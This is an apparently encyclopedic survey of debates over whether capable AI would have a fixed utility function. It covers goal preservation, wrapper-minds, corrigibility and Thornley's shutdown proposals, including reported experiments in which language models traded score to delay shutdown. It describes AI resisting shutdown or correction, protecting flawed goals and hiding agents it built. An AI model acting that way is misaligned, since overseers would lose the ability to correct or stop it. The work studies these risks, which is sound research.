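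An AI that made its learning algorithm more efficient would benefit for the rest of its existence, but if the same edit accidentally altered its goals, the damage would last just as long. Omohundro therefore expected a self-improving AI to study itself closely before changing anything, and to make its goals explicit so that later versions could preserve them.

He recognised three exceptions:

- A utility function might refer to itself. For example, an agent whose utility depended on how long its stored utility function had the value zero would do best by rewriting that function.
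- Storing a utility function might take up so much memory that the agent would gain by deleting parts it never expected to use.
- An agent might gain by adding a desire for revenge to its utility function and showing this to its rivals. The threat could deter them from attacking, even though carrying it out would be costly.

Omohundro thought the first two were unlikely to matter in practice. The third, which he credited to Carl Shulman, seems more important, because an AI that deals with other powerful agents might often gain from making a binding threat or promise.

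In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), Omohundro used "drives" to mean tendencies, such as goal preservation, that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2016), Benson-Tilsen and Soares described the existing arguments for these drives as "purely philosophical" and built a mathematical model to test some of them. In the model, extra resources can only widen an agent's options, so the agent will tend to take resources even from regions whose condition does not affect its utility. But the model gives the agent a fixed utility function from the start, so it can't show that an agent would acquire such a function or keep it. Other researchers have studied goal preservation with formal models of agents that can rewrite themselves.

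### What the view leaves open

On the predictive view, nobody needs to program a utility function into an AI. Yudkowsky claims only that Robert's choices fit a price per life; Robert may never have thought of a number. If Robert accepts every option that costs less than $500,000 per life and refuses every one that costs more than $600,000, and no option falls in between, then prices of $510,000 and $590,000 fit his choices equally well.

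Omohundro went further, expecting advanced AI to write its preferences as an explicit utility function. This would easily rule out circular preferences, because the function assigns each outcome a number and numbers can't be ranked in a circle. He concluded that people should choose the function early, or the systems would choose their own.

The view also allows early AI systems to be incoherent. An AI might begin with a mixture of habits and conflicting drives, and become more coherent only as training or self-modification removed the conflicts. Inconsistency in current systems therefore does not refute a prediction about much more capable ones, though how capable a system must be before the prediction applies remains an open question.

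The view also does not imply that the final utility function will match what the designers rewarded. Yudkowsky imagined a company that trains an AI to obey people safely and sees it behave well for a while. As the AI modifies itself, it settles on a utility function that grew out of some accidental feature of its training. The best way to satisfy that function might be to fill the universe with tiny molecular structures that happen to be shaped like paperclips. This was his account of the "paperclip maximiser", a well-known example of a dangerous AI that people often describe instead as a machine built to run a paperclip factory.

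## The view that a capable mind need not have a fixed goal

People often change what they want, and some critics of the predictive view see no reason a capable AI would be different. Most of them accept that such an AI would plan well, but they doubt that all its planning would serve one goal that nothing it learned could change.

### A goal wrapped around the abilities

Two posts on the forum LessWrong present one version of the objection. The second, *wrapper-minds are the enemy* (2022) by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, describes a standard picture of an AI with many abilities, such as playing chess, proving theorems and working out what people are thinking. An outer loop with a single goal chooses which ability to use at any moment, and nothing that happens inside the loop can revise the goal. Nostalgebraist calls an AI with this structure a wrapper-mind.

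On this view, a mind's competence comes from its abilities rather than from a fixed goal. A paperclip maximiser that is good at chess owes this to its chess routine, since the instruction to maximise paperclips contains nothing about how to win at chess. The same goes for more general abilities, such as planning. Someone who wins a chess tournament, rents a car with the prize money and drives to the supermarket for milk has to reason across several areas of life, but doesn't need one lifelong goal that directs everything they do. Humans became far more capable than other apes without acquiring such a goal.

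Some AI systems have a wrapper because their designers built one. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, ran its neural network inside a search procedure aimed at winning. nostalgebraist points out that the network plays well even without the search. This is weak evidence about more general systems, since the designers trained the network only to play Go.

Goal preservation explains why a wrapper-mind would last, but not why one would arise. Gandhi refuses the pill because he already has a settled goal, and a wrapper-mind would protect its goal for the same reason. The coherence argument doesn't explain why a wrapper-mind would arise either, since it allows an agent's preferences to change over time.

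The usual answer is that an agent with shifting goals would stabilise them, as Alice and the werewolf might. This could produce a fixed goal, but only if each version of the agent cares what happens after its goals change and can influence it. Someone whose interests drift from astronomy to gardening rarely meets these conditions, and an AI might not either.

The question matters to nostalgebraist because a powerful wrapper-mind would be dangerous even to someone who shared most of its preferences. An AI without a wrapper might be unsure about morality and open to persuasion, as people are. One commenter replied that such an AI might still decide to build a wrapper-mind, because a machine with a fixed goal would use the universe's resources most efficiently.

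### Whether training would produce a wrapper

The forum post *in defense of wrapper minds* gives a different account of where a fixed goal would come from. Suppose an AI trains in an environment too varied for it to store a habit for every situation, so it has to invent new ones as it goes. If training rewards some result R, it will strengthen a component that invents habits leading to R and weaken one that invents habits that don't. The component must also be able to overrule old habits that stop leading to R when circumstances change. So training would tend to produce a component that ranks above all the others and aims at R, or something close to it.

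Critics commenting on the post agreed that a capable AI needs some way of inventing habits, but saw no reason it had to rank above everything else. The AI's existing values could trigger a planner when necessary, and the AI could store the results and carry on as before. For example, a habit of looking for a way back to familiar ground when the surroundings seemed strange could start the planner and then stop it. The critics also pointed to evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes but gave them a planning ability they can use for almost any purpose.

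They added that training can't distinguish an AI that wants R from one that wants something else and produces R to avoid being changed. The defender of wrapper-minds accepted that training might instil only an approximation of R, and ended up "ambivalent on the structure" of the habit-inventing component. The training argument gives good reason to expect a general planner in a capable AI, but much weaker reason to expect that the planner would always serve the same goal.

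### Values that negotiate

Quintin Pope, an AI alignment researcher who replied to nostalgebraist, described how an AI could have multiple goals rather than one. Training strengthens whatever internal processes led to success, so an AI would pick up many values, each suited to the situations in which it had been useful. A value might strongly influence the AI in some situations and have no effect in others. On Pope's account, neither an AI nor a person has a list of "true" values underlying this variety.

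Such a system could extend its values to new situations. Pope's example is a person with ordinary values, such as not stealing and being nice, who has to choose a charity. These values give little guidance, so the person considers utilitarianism, the theory that the right action is the one that produces the most well-being overall. Utilitarianism helps with the choice of charity, but it also has implications for stealing, which the older values already covered. The person therefore looks for cases where utilitarianism and the older values conflict, and in each one can amend the theory, limit it to questions such as charity, or reject it. The result might be a modified theory, such as one that judges general rules instead of single acts.

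Pope thinks that in most learning systems able to acquire values, existing values would benefit from a new value that can handle new situations, as long as the new value doesn't displace them. He also thinks an AI could share many human values without sharing all of them, and that a partial match would be much easier to achieve than an exact one and still worth having. But he doubts that people could change the values of a much more intelligent AI by talking to it.

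A defender of the standard picture can reply that the negotiation would end in one joint utility function. Without an agreed rate of exchange between its values, the AI could make losing trades like Alice's with the apples and oranges.

Pope accepts much of this. He thinks that if the parts of an agent were rational enough, they would agree on a policy under which no value could be better satisfied without another being less satisfied, and the agent would then act as if it had a utility function. But that agreement covers only the values the agent already has. If the agent later meets a new kind of situation and acquires another value, it has to renegotiate how it trades its values off against one another, and its utility function changes. A permanent agreement would have to specify in advance how to treat every value the agent might ever acquire. The reply is therefore a reason to expect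 an agent to have one utility function at a time, but not to keep the same one.

### Knowing what people meant and not caring

Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, objected to stories in which a very capable AI acts on an absurd reading of its instructions. In the story behind his title, someone programs a machine to maximise human pleasure, and it puts everyone on an intravenous drip of dopamine, a brain chemical associated with pleasure. Loosemore thought that people believed such stories because they imagined only one kind of AI, which stores its knowledge as explicit statements, reasons from them by logic, and uses an expected utility function to compare states of the world.

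Loosemore contrasted this with "swarm relaxation", in which many small elements keep adjusting to one another until they satisfy as many weak constraints as they can. A constraint in favour of pleasure might push towards the drip, but a great many others, about consent or what the programmers would think, would push against it. He took human minds to work this way, so he counted about seven billion swarm relaxation systems that worked at a human level, and no logical AIs that did.

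The count shows that minds of this type can be intelligent, but is poor evidence about what a machine of this type would want. Human minds get their constraints from biology and upbringing, and even so, one conviction sometimes overrides everything else. An AI whose constraints came from elsewhere might settle on a plan that people would find absurd.

Loosemore argued that a logical AI would not go through with the dopamine plan either. It would know that its concepts were vague, that its probabilities could be wrong, and that it had cut its reasoning short for lack of time. If its programmers told it the plan was a mistake, it could dismiss them only by treating its conclusions as infallible, which Loosemore called the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. He predicted that the AI would notice the contradiction and redesign itself as a swarm relaxation system.

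The usual reply is that the AI would know what its makers meant and would not care. *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?* describes Yudkowsky as holding that the AI would listen to its programmers' protests and understand that they now saw the goal as a mistake, but would carry on because nobody had programmed it to want what they wanted.

This reply shows that the AI need not consider itself infallible. It could be quite unsure whether the drip would maximise pleasure, and change its mind when it got better evidence. But the protests are mainly evidence about what the programmers want, and the AI's utility function doesn't depend on that. Telling the AI to adopt better values once it was clever enough to understand them wouldn't be enough either, because the programmers would have to write that instruction beforehand, using whatever criteria for "better" they had at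 the time.

Loosemore suggested that part of the AI's program could check its plans against the programmers' intentions. Yudkowsky had considered this and warned that an AI told to maximise the programmers' satisfaction might rewire their brains. Loosemore asked why it would do that without consulting them first, as it was supposed to. The answer depends on how the programmers write the check. Rewiring their brains is a good way to maximise their satisfaction, but it would break a rule against acting without their prior approval. The check therefore works only if the programmers write the rule correctly, which was Yudkowsky's original worry.

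The "knows but doesn't care" reply, however, assumes that the AI has a separate utility function, written by people and unaffected by anything the AI learns. Loosemore's main claim was that a capable AI need not have this design. If an AI learns what people mean before it has firm goals, its makers can try to train it to act on that understanding. They might fail, because an AI can understand an intention without being motivated by it, but the reply does not show that they would.

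### Goals that develop with experience

Pei Wang, an AI researcher at Temple University, debated Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Singularity Institute, in the *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue* (2012). Wang defines intelligence as the ability to adapt with insufficient knowledge and resources. Wang argues that an intelligent system uses its beliefs to derive new goals from its original ones. Because those beliefs are incomplete, the new goals need not follow logically from the original ones and may conflict with one another.

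For example, an AI that starts with the goal of pleasing its teacher might come to believe that reading does so, and adopt reading as a goal. Years later it might spend most of its time reading, whether or not this still pleases anyone. Wang concluded that an AI's original goals would not always dominate its decisions, and that its safety would depend mainly on its education. He compared the hope of designing a safe AI to requiring parents to have only babies who would never become criminals.

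Muehlhauser replied that an AI would change only its instrumental goals in response to experience, since these are means to something else, and would have a reason to preserve its final goals, which it pursues for their own sake. In the example, the AI would stop reading when it noticed that reading no longer pleased the teacher. This works if the AI remembers why it adopted each goal and has time to check whether the reason still holds, but Wang was describing systems that often lack the time and knowledge to do this. Greater capability might not help, because a more capable system would probably have more goals to check as well as more resources for checking them.

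Wang thought that people could guarantee an AI system's safety only by fixing its goals, knowledge and resources, and that the system would then be no more intelligent than an ordinary computer. He did not claim that having goals that can change would make AI safe.

Ben Goertzel, who was developing an AI system called OpenCog, was more hopeful about where the changes would lead. In the *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012), he considered an AI that wanted to reshape every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse. Pursuing an explicit goal takes a lot of computation, so Goertzel thought that other processes would partly drive any real AI and might lead it away from such a stupid goal. Muehlhauser answered that the goal was stupid only by the standards of some other goal. Goertzel tentatively explained that an intelligent system that could revise its goals as it interacted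 with the world would be very unlikely to end up with this one. He admitted that he had no rigorous argument for this, and said that Muehlhauser had no rigorous argument that such an AI was possible.

The *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (2012) discusses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. Goertzel allowed that this might be true, but expected intelligence and goals to be closely connected in practice. He doubted, for instance, that a superintelligence would stick to calculating the digits of pi. A reader objected that people have happily devoted their lives to problems like that.

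Goertzel is probably right that an AI's goals will depend on how it develops, since nobody builds minds by picking them at random. But this doesn't mean a badly chosen goal will drift towards a sensible one. In *On the Preservation of Goals in Self-Modifying AI Systems* (2008), Goertzel himself had treated "goal drift" as a problem designers should try to reduce.

### Whether changing a final goal can be rational

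For Wang and Goertzel, a change of goal is mostly something that happens to an agent. Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, argues that an agent can also change its final goal for good reasons. He is responding to the claim, which he calls the finality argument, that a rational agent would never change its final goal, for the same reason that Gandhi refuses the pill.

Totschnig thinks two obvious objections to this are inconclusive. The first is that people sometimes change their deepest aims, but perhaps they do so only because their aims were never well defined. The second is that people regard a willingness to reconsider one's goals as a sign of intelligence, but that willingness might be peculiar to human intelligence.

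His own objection is that what a goal means to an agent depends on how the agent understands the world. An AI with the goal of making paperclips has to decide whether an object still counts as a paperclip when no paper is left and nobody is alive to use it. If the AI decides it doesn't, it will leave most of the universe alone. More technical instructions would not avoid the problem, because technical terms depend on scientific theories that may be wrong. Suppose someone today received a goal that mentioned phlogiston, a substance that early chemists thought burning things gave off. They could treat the goal as meaningless or work out what whoever wrote it would have wanted if they had known modern chemistry.

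Bostrom describes cases like this as an AI coming to understand an unchanged goal better. That description fits AIs that have a rule for telling better interpretations from worse ones, as the value learners described earlier do. But the goal that mentions phlogiston contains no such rule, and an agent could respond to it in either way without misreading it. Totschnig adds that even if a goal's wording never changed, people could not predict how a superhuman AI would come to interpret it, so the wording would give them little control.

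One of nostalgebraist's examples is harder to redescribe as better understanding. A child who loves spaceships at eight may love astronautical engineering at eighteen and the theory of spin glasses, a kind of disordered magnet, at thirty. Each interest grew out of the one before, but the eight-year-old had no rule that picked out spin glasses as the thing to love. In a wrapper-mind, all the thirty-year-old's abilities would still serve the eight-year-old's idea of a spaceship.

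Totschnig puts more weight on another argument, about whether an agent considers its goal valid. He thinks a general intelligence would understand what goals are, including that a goal has authority only if some value supports it. It would therefore drop a goal it could not support with any value it recognised. He expects this whether values come from the objective world, reason, the agent's evolution or its own will.

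The "knows but doesn't care" reply applies here too. An AI might agree that nothing justified its goal and pursue it as hard as before. Totschnig must also assume that an agent will be less motivated to pursue a goal it judges groundless. This is plausible for an AI that chooses its actions by reasoning about what it ought to do, but not for one that simply computes expected utilities. However, the finality argument covers only changes that the agent chooses, and experience or argument could change an agent's goal without any such choice.

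Totschnig concludes that people need not fear a paperclip maximiser, but also cannot hope to keep a superhuman AI under their control. His argument supports the second claim better than the first. An AI that revised its goal might adopt one that was just as bad for people. And as a commenter on nostalgebraist's earlier post pointed out, a mind that kept changing its goals would still pursue resources and other things that are useful for most goals.

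## The view that AI should not be given a single utility function

Other critics accept that people could build a capable AI with one fixed utility function, but argue that they shouldn't. They mainly worry that the designers would probably get the function wrong, and would then have to correct a machine that had a reason to stop them.

Suppose an AI manages a hospital's beds, and its designers forgot to include patients' privacy in its utility function. Protecting privacy would use resources that the AI needs for its present goals, so it has a reason to stop the designers from adding privacy to the function. Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people for the same reason, but the AI would be protecting its designers' mistake.

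Researchers call an AI corrigible if it accepts correction. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) lists four conditions for corrigibility that Nate Soares and colleagues proposed in 2015. A corrigible AI tolerates or helps with attempts to alter it or turn it off, doesn't manipulate or deceive its programmers, tends to repair broken safety measures, and preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it develops. Much of the later debate concerns only turning the AI off.

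### Why complete preferences make shutdown hard

Designers could give the AI some utility for shutting down when told to, but the right amount is difficult to set. If the AI expects 50 units of utility from carrying on and 50 from shutting down, it has no reason to interfere with its off switch. If a new opportunity raises the expected utility of carrying on to 51, the AI has a reason to prevent shutdown. If a setback lowers it to 49, the AI has a reason to cause its own shutdown.

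In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proved that a similar difficulty affects a wider class of agents than expected-utility maximisers. A simple version of his argument assumes only that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. Suppose an AI makes money for its user. To be useful, it must prefer A+, in which it runs for a long time and makes $2, to A, in which it runs for just as long and makes $1. Let S be an outcome in which someone shuts it down early.

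Completeness rules out preferential gaps, so the AI can lack a preference only by being indifferent. If it is indifferent between S and A, it prefers A+ to S, and if it is indifferent between S and A+, it prefers S to A. Either way, it has a preference about early shutdown in at least one case. A useful AI will distinguish between many amounts of money, and it can be indifferent between S and at most one of them.

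An AI that has preferences about being shut down might act on them. Thornley considers an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone, try to stop people from pressing it, or try to get them to press it. Under certain conditions, an agent that prefers to stay on will try to stop them, and one that prefers to shut down will try to get them to press it. He also proves that more patient agents will give up more now to control the button later. This is a problem because an AI needs patience to be useful for long projects.

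### A deliberate preferential gap

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes giving up completeness by training an AI to have preferences only between outcomes in which it runs for the same length of time. The AI would have a preferential gap between an early shutdown and a late one, and no improvement to either outcome, however large, would close that gap.

Thornley doesn't expect a competent AI with no preference between early and late shutdown to choose at random whether to resist it. He argues that a competent AI is never certain when shutdown will come. There is some chance of an early shutdown and some chance of a late one whether or not it resists, so resisting only shifts the odds. He expects a competent agent not to give up anything to shift the odds between outcomes when it has no preference between them. Similarly, if an ice-cream shop spins a wheel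 to pick your flavour, you won't bribe anyone to bias the spin if you have no preference among the flavours.

In Thornley's example, an AI cares only about making paperclips. Resisting shutdown costs it one paperclip but makes a late shutdown much more likely.

| Choice | Paperclips if shutdown is early | Paperclips if shutdown is late | Chance of late shutdown | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
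| Allow shutdown | 1 | 3 | 10% | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 | 2 | 90% | 1.8 |

An agent that maximised expected paperclips would resist shutdown. Thornley's agent compares the choices separately for each shutdown time, and it allows shutdown because doing so yields one more paperclip in both cases. Its goal is just as bad as the first agent's, but people can still turn it off. Thornley therefore presents the gap in the agent's preferences as a safeguard in case designers fail to give an AI good goals.

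The argument works only if resisting shutdown has some downside for the agent. It also implies that the agent will be reckless, because the agent ignores how its actions affect its chance of being shut down. It would rather steal $2 than earn $1, even if stealing made an early shutdown almost certain. Thornley accepts this because people could shut the agent down and retrain it, but that helps only if the harm it has already done is small enough to repair.

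Thorstad objects that the gap would also make AI less useful. In a small maze where an agent collects coins and can press a button to get more time, an ordinary agent learns to press the button whenever this lets it collect more coins. Thornley's agent presses it only half the time, however many coins the extra time would bring. It can still plan ahead, because it compares what different plans would achieve if it ran for a long time. But it won't put effort into getting that time, and for some tasks this would be a serious loss.

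### Training models to have the gap

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, first tested a training method on simple agents in small grids. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extended it to neural networks and language models. In training, the AI faces the same situation many times without remembering its earlier attempts, and gets less reward for repeating a shutdown time. The reward also depends on how the AI's score compares with the best possible score for that shutdown time, so running for longer does not in itself earn more reward. The AI earns the most reward by choosing a shutdown time at random and then doing the task as well as it can in the time available.

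In October 2026 the researchers reported that the order of the options had partly caused some of their language-model results. *Towards shutdownable agents* gives the results of rerunning the experiments with larger models and the options in random order. The researchers trained four models on 2,048 prompts. In a typical prompt, the model must analyse data for an economist. It can shut down after 50,000 steps with an analysis that scores 5 or 3 out of 10, or after 100,000 steps with one that scores 9 or 7. A model with the intended gap in its preferences would choose at random between the 5 and the 9, and never choose the 3 or the 7.

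The researchers tested the models on 500 new prompts and measured how randomly they chose between shutdown times, from 0 for always choosing the same one to 1 for an even split. The trained models scored between 0.65 and 0.88, compared with 0.02 to 0.06 for models given ordinary training on the same prompts. The trained models also achieved at least 99% of the score available for the shutdown time they chose.

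A harder test checked whether the models would give up points to delay shutdown, an option the training prompts had never offered. In one prompt, the chance of an early shutdown was 65%. The model could cut this to 25% by writing a script, but the time spent on it would lower its score by two points regardless of when shutdown came. Writing the script would raise its expected score from 5.1 to 5.5, but a model with the intended gap would decline. The researchers also ran a version in which this trade raised the expected score by at most 0.6 points. The table shows how often each model made the trade.

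| Model | Main test, ordinary training | Main test, gap training | Small-gain test, ordinary training | Small-gain test, gap training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87.0% | 67.7% | 70.9% | 44.6% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98.4% | 93.4% | 90.7% | 73.4% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86.1% | 66.2% | 75.7% | 48.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94.4% | 75.4% | 92.9% | 71.2% |

The training reduced payment in every model, and not just by making the models' answers more random. When delaying shutdown raised their scores with no downside, the trained models still chose to delay it at least 95% of the time. When delaying shutdown lowered their expected score, they chose to delay it at most 8% of the time. But they still paid in most answers on the main test, so the training moved them only part of the way towards the behaviour Thornley wants. The models were also only answering questions about shutdown, which is weak evidence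 about what they would do if someone tried to stop them in the middle of a real task.

### When good principles conflict

Eckersley (2018), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, has a different objection, which applies to AI that makes high-stakes decisions about people's lives. Philosophers have proved that some sets of plausible principles for comparing populations are inconsistent. One such theorem, due to Gustaf Arrhenius, has four conditions, each of which assumes that other things are equal:

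- **Quality:** Some population in which everyone has the same very high welfare is at least as good as any population with very low positive welfare.
- **Inequality aversion:** Take any group of people who are equally well off, and any two lower levels of welfare. If we add a large enough group at the lowest level, it would be at least as good for everyone to have the middle level instead.
- **Egalitarian dominance:** If two populations are the same size, and everyone in the first is equally well off and better off than everyone in the second, the first is better.
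- **Dominance addition:** Making everyone better off and adding people whose lives are worth living does not make a population worse.

To see the conflict, suppose that a million people with welfare 100 satisfy the quality condition, and that welfare of 3 or less counts as very low. Now compare four worlds:

1. A million people have welfare 100.
2. The same million people have welfare 101, and there is also an enormous group with welfare 1.
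3. There are as many people as in world 2, and all of them have welfare 2.
4. There are as many people as in world 3, and all of them have welfare 3.

By dominance addition, world 2 is no worse than world 1. By inequality aversion, world 3 is at least as good as world 2 if the added group is large enough. By egalitarian dominance, world 4 is better than world 3. It follows that world 4 is better than world 1, which contradicts the quality condition, by which world 1 is at least as good as world 4.

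A utility function ranks all worlds by giving each one a number, so it must violate at least one of the conditions. Eckersley points out that learning the function from people doesn't help if the result is still a complete ranking. Some philosophers give up a condition, for example by accepting that a vast population with lives barely worth living could be better than a smaller, very happy one. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build any such answer into a machine while people disagree so much about it.

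Instead, Eckersley suggests that an AI could leave some comparisons undecided. It would have to leave at least two undecided in the cycle above, because any three of the comparisons settle the fourth by transitivity. Alternatively, the AI could assign probabilities to different complete rankings. At least one of the four conditions would then have a 25% or greater chance of being violated. For example, the AI could divide its confidence equally among four rankings that each violate a different condition.

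The AI would also need a rule for acting on its uncertainty. One of Eckersley's suggestions is to take the action most likely to be best if it leads by a wide enough margin, and otherwise to ask a person. If the AI averaged the rankings' utilities, as a value learner does, it would have a complete ranking again and would violate one of the conditions. The theorem is therefore a good argument against a single utility function only for someone who is more confident in all four conditions than in completeness.

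Eckersley also conjectures that a powerful AI certain of an open-ended goal will almost always try to disempower others, while one uncertain of its goal will try to disempower only those who threaten a wide range of goals. Eckersley doesn't prove either claim, and the second seems doubtful, because an AI unsure which of two goals was right might still seek control of resources that would help with both.

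### Standards that fit a role

Even a utility function that matched people's preferences perfectly might be the wrong target. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and that these preferences change over time and with context. A utility function records how strongly someone prefers one thing to another, but not the reasons for that preference.

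"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" proposes that an AI should meet standards suited to its social role, negotiated by everyone with a stake in them, instead of trying to satisfy people's preferences. A specialised system would follow standards for its task, and a general assistant would follow an ideal of what a good assistant does. If a client asked an accounting AI to hide some income from the tax authorities, an AI that tried to satisfy the client's preferences would have a reason to help, but one that followed the standards of the accounting profession would refuse, however strong those preferences were.

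On this view, society would have many AI systems with different standards, and nobody would need to combine everyone's preferences into one function. An AI could have consistent preferences within a task without a utility function that covered everything. But people would still have to agree on the standards and decide what to do when two standards conflicted. For instance, a medical assistant might have to choose between keeping a patient's secret and protecting someone else.

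### Acts that no benefit can justify

*Absolutist AI* (Barrington, 2023) proposes forbidding an AI from doing certain things whatever the benefits. If an AI concludes that it should kill millions of people, it might be right, but it is far more likely to have faulty goals, so a ban should improve its behaviour. A ban could also protect people from an AI that maximised well-being exactly as instructed. Such an AI might use the resources that support a hundred people to support a million artificial beings instead, each ten times happier.

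Barrington thinks this would make correction easier too. The AI could prefer to stay on but have duties not to interfere with its shutdown button and to comply when someone pressed it. Its designers would not have to balance the utility of shutting down against the utility of staying on.

A ban on any risk of killing would stop the AI from driving to the supermarket. Barrington's AI instead works out the expected seriousness of its violations, rounds it, and uses expected value to choose between actions that tie. Suppose killing one person counts as 1 and the AI rounds to the nearest 0.1. A one-in-a-million risk of killing one person rounds to zero, so the AI can drive if the trip is worth it. The same risk of killing a billion people counts as 1,000, so the AI would refuse it. To stop the AI from taking many small risks, Barrington suggests rounding more finely once it has taken some.

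This AI isn't an expected-utility agent, because its choices can violate the independence axiom. In Barrington's example, Ronnie has a duty not to kill but no duty to save lives. He is aiming a hundred-chamber revolver with one bullet at Amber. If the bullet is in the first chamber, firing will kill her but save many other people. If it is anywhere else, firing will only frighten her. If Ronnie knew whether the bullet was in the first chamber, he would not fire in either case. But when he doesn't know, he rounds the 1% risk of killing her to zero and fires because of the lives he might save.

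Barrington doesn't expect training to gradually remove the constraints. Designers could penalise the AI for taking forbidden risks, even when those risks turned out well, or train a second component to veto them. But the AI would still have an incentive to find harmful acts that the constraints didn't cover, so designers would have to describe the forbidden acts very precisely.

### What AI companies write down

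The companies that make the leading language models describe their models' intended values in prose. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, around five values. The most basic is faithfulness to what people intend, within firm limits that OpenAI sets. OpenAI expects more capable models to need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its model Claude also explains values and priorities in prose. It relies mainly on Claude's judgement but adds a few absolute prohibitions like those Barrington recommends.

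Neither document assigns a number to every outcome, so both are closer to the critics' proposals than to the original plan for friendly AI. But companies also train their models with numerical rewards, and a model's preferences may not have the structure its makers describe.

### How a single utility function might still work

A defender of giving AI a single utility function can say that such an AI might still accept correction if it treated a shutdown request as evidence, like the robot in the off-switch game. Suppose an AI assigns a utility of 0 to shutting down, 10 to carrying on if all is well, and −1,000 to carrying on if it is about to cause a catastrophe. If it thinks the chance of catastrophe is 0.1%, carrying on has an expected utility of about 9. If a shutdown request raises its estimate of that chance to 5%, the expected utility falls to −40.5, and the AI shuts down.

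Thorstad uses this kind of reasoning to argue that shutdown may be less difficult than Thornley suggests. But the argument works only if the AI's utility function already counts the relevant harm. If the hospital AI's utility function gave no weight to privacy, the AI could learn from a request that it was violating patients' privacy and still have no reason to stop.

The AI must also stay uncertain about what people want. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, proved that a robot helping a perfectly rational person will always remain under that person's supervision. If the person is less than perfectly rational, the robot must represent its uncertainty about their preferences. People with preferential gaps can look irrational to the robot, because they may choose differently when offered the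 same options twice. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that giving the person or the AI more information doesn't reliably help, since it can make the AI defer either more or less.

Designers could also write obedience into a utility function over whole histories. Thorstad compares this to a dog that wants to eat something disgusting but drops it when told to, because it also prefers to obey. Thornley's theorem about the shutdown button assumes that the agent has no aversion to interfering with the button as such. An AI that cared about people's wishes could violate this assumption and still have complete preferences.

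Thornley doubts that training could reliably produce such an AI, because what counts as resisting shutdown depends on what people want. For example, it is acceptable for an AI to avoid shutdown by pleasing its user, but not by manipulating them. He thinks it would be easier to train an AI to have no preference about when it shuts down.

The weight given to obedience also matters. If disobeying lowers an AI's utility by 1,000 and everything else it values is worth at most 100, it will never knowingly disobey. But it will accept a 5% chance of disobeying for any gain above 50. Benavoli and colleagues avoid such trade-offs by giving shutdown instructions absolute priority over other tasks, which means abandoning the continuity axiom.

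Defenders can also doubt that a deliberate gap in an agent's preferences would last. If gaps exposed the agent to losing trades, it might close them by forming new preferences. Thornley replies that the agent could avoid such losses by making a plan and sticking to it. Later training could also close the gap. For example, rewarding an AI for finishing long tasks could teach it to prefer late shutdowns.

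An AI with the gap might also build other AIs without it. In the discussion under *Towards shutdownable agents*, a supporter of the proposal concedes that the gap alone doesn't rule this out. The supporter expects exact copies to inherit the gap, and expects people to notice other new agents because the AI wouldn't give anything up to delay its own shutdown by hiding them. But it might hide them for another reason, such as protecting a project it wanted them to finish.

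## Whether avoiding sure losses requires maximising expected utility

The coherence argument starts from the premise that an agent whose choices fit no utility function will follow a dominated strategy in some situations. Supporters usually call this premise a theorem. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley examines the theorems they cite and concludes that none proves the premise.

### What the theorems assume

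Completeness is one of the four axioms of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, so an agent with a preferential gap is not an expected-utility agent. But the theorem does not address losses, so it gives no reason to think that the gap will cause the agent any loss.

Leonard Savage's theorem has the same form. Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities in a lottery as given, whereas Savage derived both probabilities and utilities from the agent's preferences. Like them, he assumed that those preferences were complete and proved nothing about losses.

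Dutch book arguments concern sure losses, but they constrain only an agent's beliefs. A Dutch book is a set of bets that together lose money however things turn out. An agent will accept one if its degrees of belief break the rules of probability, for example if it assigns 0.6 to a coin landing heads and 0.7 to tails. An agent whose probabilities follow the rules could still have incomplete preferences over outcomes.

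The complete class theorem, on which Yudkowsky relied, comes closest to what the coherence argument requires. Suppose an agent must choose one of three policies before it knows whether it will rain. Policy P scores 4 in rain and 0 in sunshine, policy Q scores 0 in rain and 4 in sunshine, and policy R scores 1 either way. R is never the best choice, because whatever the probability of rain, either P or Q has an expected score of at least 2. R is also dominated, because tossing a coin to choose between P and Q gives an expected score of 2 in both rain and sunshine. The theorem shows that, in general, a policy avoids domination if and only if it maximises expected utility for some set of probabilities that gives every possible state a probability above zero.

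Thornley points out that the theorem assumes complete and transitive preferences, without which outcomes can't all be scored on a single numerical scale. The theorem therefore shows how an agent that already has such a scale should handle uncertainty, but it doesn't show that an agent needs one to avoid losses.

Supporters can still use a money pump to argue for completeness. Thornley replies that a money-pump argument is not a theorem, because it depends on assumptions about how the agent would respond to the trades.

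### A money pump for gaps

Consider again the agent that can't compare a Fabergé egg with a wedding album. Let A be the egg plus a dollar, A− the egg alone, and B the album. The agent prefers A to A−, but it has a preferential gap between A and B and another between B and A−. It starts with A.

1. A trader offers it B in exchange for A. It has no preference between them, so it might accept.
2. The trader then offers it A− in exchange for B. Again it has no preference, so it might accept.

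If the agent accepts both trades, it ends up with only the egg, when it could have kept the egg and the dollar. It has followed a dominated strategy, although it never traded anything for something it liked less.

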